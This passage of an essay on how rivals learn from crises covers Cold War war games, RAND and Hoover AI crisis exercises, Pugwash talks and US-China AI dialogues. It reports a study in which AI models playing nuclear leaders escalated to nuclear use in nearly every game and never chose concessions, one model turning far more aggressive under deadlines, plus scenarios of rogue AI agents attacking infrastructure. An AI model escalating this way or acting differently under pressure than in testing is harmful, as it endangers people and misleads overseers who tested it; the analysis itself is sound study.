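If the first crisis in a series carries most of the risk, rivals would do best to learn before it happens. Kennedy had learned some caution from a war that began before he was born. In 1962 he read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how European governments blundered into war in 1914. According to his brother Robert, he said during the missile crisis that he did not want anyone to write a similar book called "The Missiles of October".

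But people draw different lessons from history, and in the same crisis LeMay was thinking of Munich. Exercises and joint study may work better. An exercise forces players to make decisions and deal with the consequences, and joint study lets each side hear how the other thinks.

### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon simulated a war with the Soviet Union in a game called Proud Prophet. The best-known account is in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part. Bracken writes that Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly played and that the game used real war plans. When the American side fired a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, the Soviet team treated this as an attack on its country and replied with a huge strike. The simulated death toll from the first exchanges was about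 half a billion.

Popular versions claim much more than Bracken does. An anonymous web page, *Proud Prophet*, says that every scenario ended in global annihilation and that the results "changed Reagan's nuclear policy forever". Bracken claims only that officials stopped taking certain ideas seriously, such as early nuclear use and tit-for-tat nuclear strikes. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the Pentagon blacked out most of the record it released. Even Bracken's claim is doubtful as a description of policy, since NATO did not call nuclear weapons a last resort until 1990.

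Reagan's views also have better explanations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, government records confirm his long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons. In minutes from December 1984, for example, he set "total elimination" as his goal. In his memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive, he wrote that it took him three years in office to learn that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans". The war-plan briefing and the television film of late 1983 also affected him.

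Another exercise, a game called Ivy League, is more likely to have influenced Reagan, because Thomas Reed, who worked for the National Security Council, saw him watch it in the White House in March 1982. Reed recalled red dots spreading across a map of the United States as Soviet warheads landed, until in less than an hour the country was gone. But Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech a year later, so even if the map frightened him, it did not quickly change his rhetoric toward Moscow.

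### Exercises on AI crises

RAND now runs "Day After" exercises on artificial general intelligence. It had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, who works on the series, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people take part, usually playing the president's senior security advisers. They need no preparation.

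*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a game with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

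The players found they could not prepare for every culprit at once. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would immediately need Beijing's help to lock down networks. They looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. All four groups also wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis.

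Washington and Beijing agreed on their AI incident channel the following year. There is no evidence that the exercises led to the agreement, but they gave some serving officials a reason to want a channel.

Another scenario showed how much players' conclusions depend on what they already believe. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, told six groups that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it first. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if Washington had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China, and the exercise did not settle the disagreement.

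The Hoover Institution at Stanford ran a US-China game in autumn 2025. The journalist Joshua Keating, who took part, describes it in Vox (Keating (2026), *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). American congressional staff and China specialists played China's top military commanders during a standoff over Taiwan. They had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group required a human to approve any shot, but in the next stage the system malfunctioned and killed American personnel.

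The designers had written the malfunction into the script, so the game cannot show how likely such a malfunction is, but it does show that the players had not planned for a safeguard to fail. The players were also Americans imagining how Chinese officers would act. Ashton Carter had complained of the same weakness in Schelling's Berlin games. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 game in which members of Congress faced simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The game may help them write better laws, but they will not learn from it what Beijing would do.

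These exercises have mostly produced lists of things to prepare. RAND's players wanted ways to shut down infected machines, faster analysis of AI attacks and prepared messages for the public. This kind of simple learning is useful. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more sessions, which dealt with an AI-designed virus and led to similar proposals for early warning. There is no public evidence yet that a government has changed its orders because of any of these games.

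### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Governments can also let AI systems play out a crisis, and officials may ask similar systems for advice in a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intended action, then secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" made an action more severe, and only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

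At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

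The rules explain some of this. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the game had no equivalent of Kennedy's secret missile trade, which let both leaders stop escalating.

The effect of deadlines matters more for anyone choosing an AI adviser. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against the other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios differed in other ways. Even so, officials who had tested this model only in calm conditions would have expected restraint and might have received very different advice in a crisis.

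The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Keating notes that some researchers have got less escalatory options from models by changing the models' instructions. League and Dawson (2026) also had AI players act as two nuclear powers, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

The study is much weaker evidence about human leaders. No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether they would have done better under the same rules, or whether a president would have followed a model's advice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* finds that such abstract contests offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. One possible explanation Payne gives is that the models lack the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt. Another is that human restraint has never faced a severe enough test, in which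 case people may be more similar to the models than we would like.

### How an argument about missile defence reached Moscow

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, who had analysed the fallout from Castle Bravo, helped organise the meetings. Participants came as individuals, so they could discuss ideas without committing their governments, though several of them also advised those governments.

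Their influence is easiest to trace in missile defence. Soviet leaders thought shooting down missiles was obviously a good thing. At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, two Americans, the former Pentagon research director Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued that it was dangerous. Their reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. One country builds a system to shoot down missiles.
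2. Its rival fears that it could no longer retaliate after an attack.
3. The rival adds missiles and decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.
4. Both countries have spent more, and neither is safer.

Soviet scientists at first rejected the argument against missile defences. They kept discussing it with Americans at later conferences and in a smaller joint study group, and some took it to officials in Moscow. Kosygin was still unpersuaded in June 1967, when he told Johnson and McNamara that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two missile defence sites.

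Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, gives the scientists much of the credit. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to want limits, because its missile defence system around Moscow worked poorly and the United States had begun to build its own. The scientists explained why limits on defence would make both countries safer, which is closer to shared learning. No missile defence crisis had to happen first, but their argument took eight years to become a treaty.

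### What American and Chinese experts have produced

Unofficial talks on AI have continued through the worst periods in US-China relations, according to a text published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. The centre and the Brookings Institution have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals that two participants published in September. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that the term means the same rules to both.

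Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Two weeks later the governments announced their incident channel. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because the American proposal came from the Treasury and neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' plan.

Chinese and Western scientists also agreed on red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The scientists could not require any government or company to observe these limits.

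These meetings also reveal disagreements that official statements hide. A participant told DefenseScoop (2024) about a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level". The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable. The official replied by asking what the loss would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking, but officials are still better off discovering such a difference in a meeting than after an accident.

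Good ideas may reach officials more easily in Beijing than in Washington. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI, while several American agencies share that responsibility. But AI experts have not yet found an argument as simple as the one about missile defence, and they may not have eight years to repeat it.

### Who learns when AI gives the advice?

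A new administration can lose most of its experienced staff, and the habits they formed, in a few weeks. An AI adviser could help because it would not retire or write self-serving accounts of past crises. On a president's first day, it could explain what went wrong in the 1973 alert, find the relevant records and answer questions about them.

But an AI adviser can only work from the records it has. The Pentagon's 1962 study of Cuba was written without knowledge of the missile trade, and an adviser that relied on it would have repeated that mistake for decades. Records can also disappear. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department's removal of the Able Archer documents was the first time it was known to have deleted published records from its official history.

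A new government could also replace its AI adviser. Keating reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to block the use of Anthropic's models across government in a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A model also doesn't usually learn from a crisis just by advising on it. Somebody has to put the lesson into its files, instructions or training, and that person may work for a company. AI could make institutional memory much easier to use, but people would still have to decide what to keep and whether to consult it.

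The larger risk is that people stop practising. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and colonoscopies are very different from nuclear alerts. But doctors perform colonoscopies every week, whereas few officials ever manage a nuclear crisis. If AI systems handled all the minor alarms and collisions, an officer in Perroots's position might have little experience with which to judge a serious one.

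Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information in a crisis. Regular exercises without AI advice would be a cheap way to keep people in practice.

### Can fear be rehearsed?

Information alone often failed to change leaders' behavior during the Cold War, as Khrushchev's conduct before the Cuban missile crisis showed. If Cohen is right that leaders become cautious only after fearing imminent nuclear war, exercises have a clear weakness, because participants know they are not in danger. Governments also already have much of the information about the risks of military AI. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could cause "strategic miscalculation", five years before it agreed to an incident channel.

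This is a good argument, but Cohen's view is too strict. The television film affected Reagan although he was in no danger. The missile defence treaty depended more on patient argument than on fright. A vivid exercise could have some of the film's effect, particularly if presidents and party leaders took part. Most AI exercises so far have involved staff and analysts, whose fear would matter less.

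Crisis games would help most if Americans and Chinese played them together. Each side could then see what frightened the other, and neither could dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. A good subject would be the incident in which American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's report. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary disasters to notice a real one. Officials would also find it harder to dismiss a joint study of a real incident as science fiction, though Washington would have to share embarrassing details.

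Even the best exercises probably can't replace the fright of a real crisis, but they can save time after one. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis quickly partly because both governments had already suggested one. Washington and Beijing will act faster after a serious, frightening AI incident if their officials have already agreed on what counts as an incident, tested the communication channel and met the people who will answer it.
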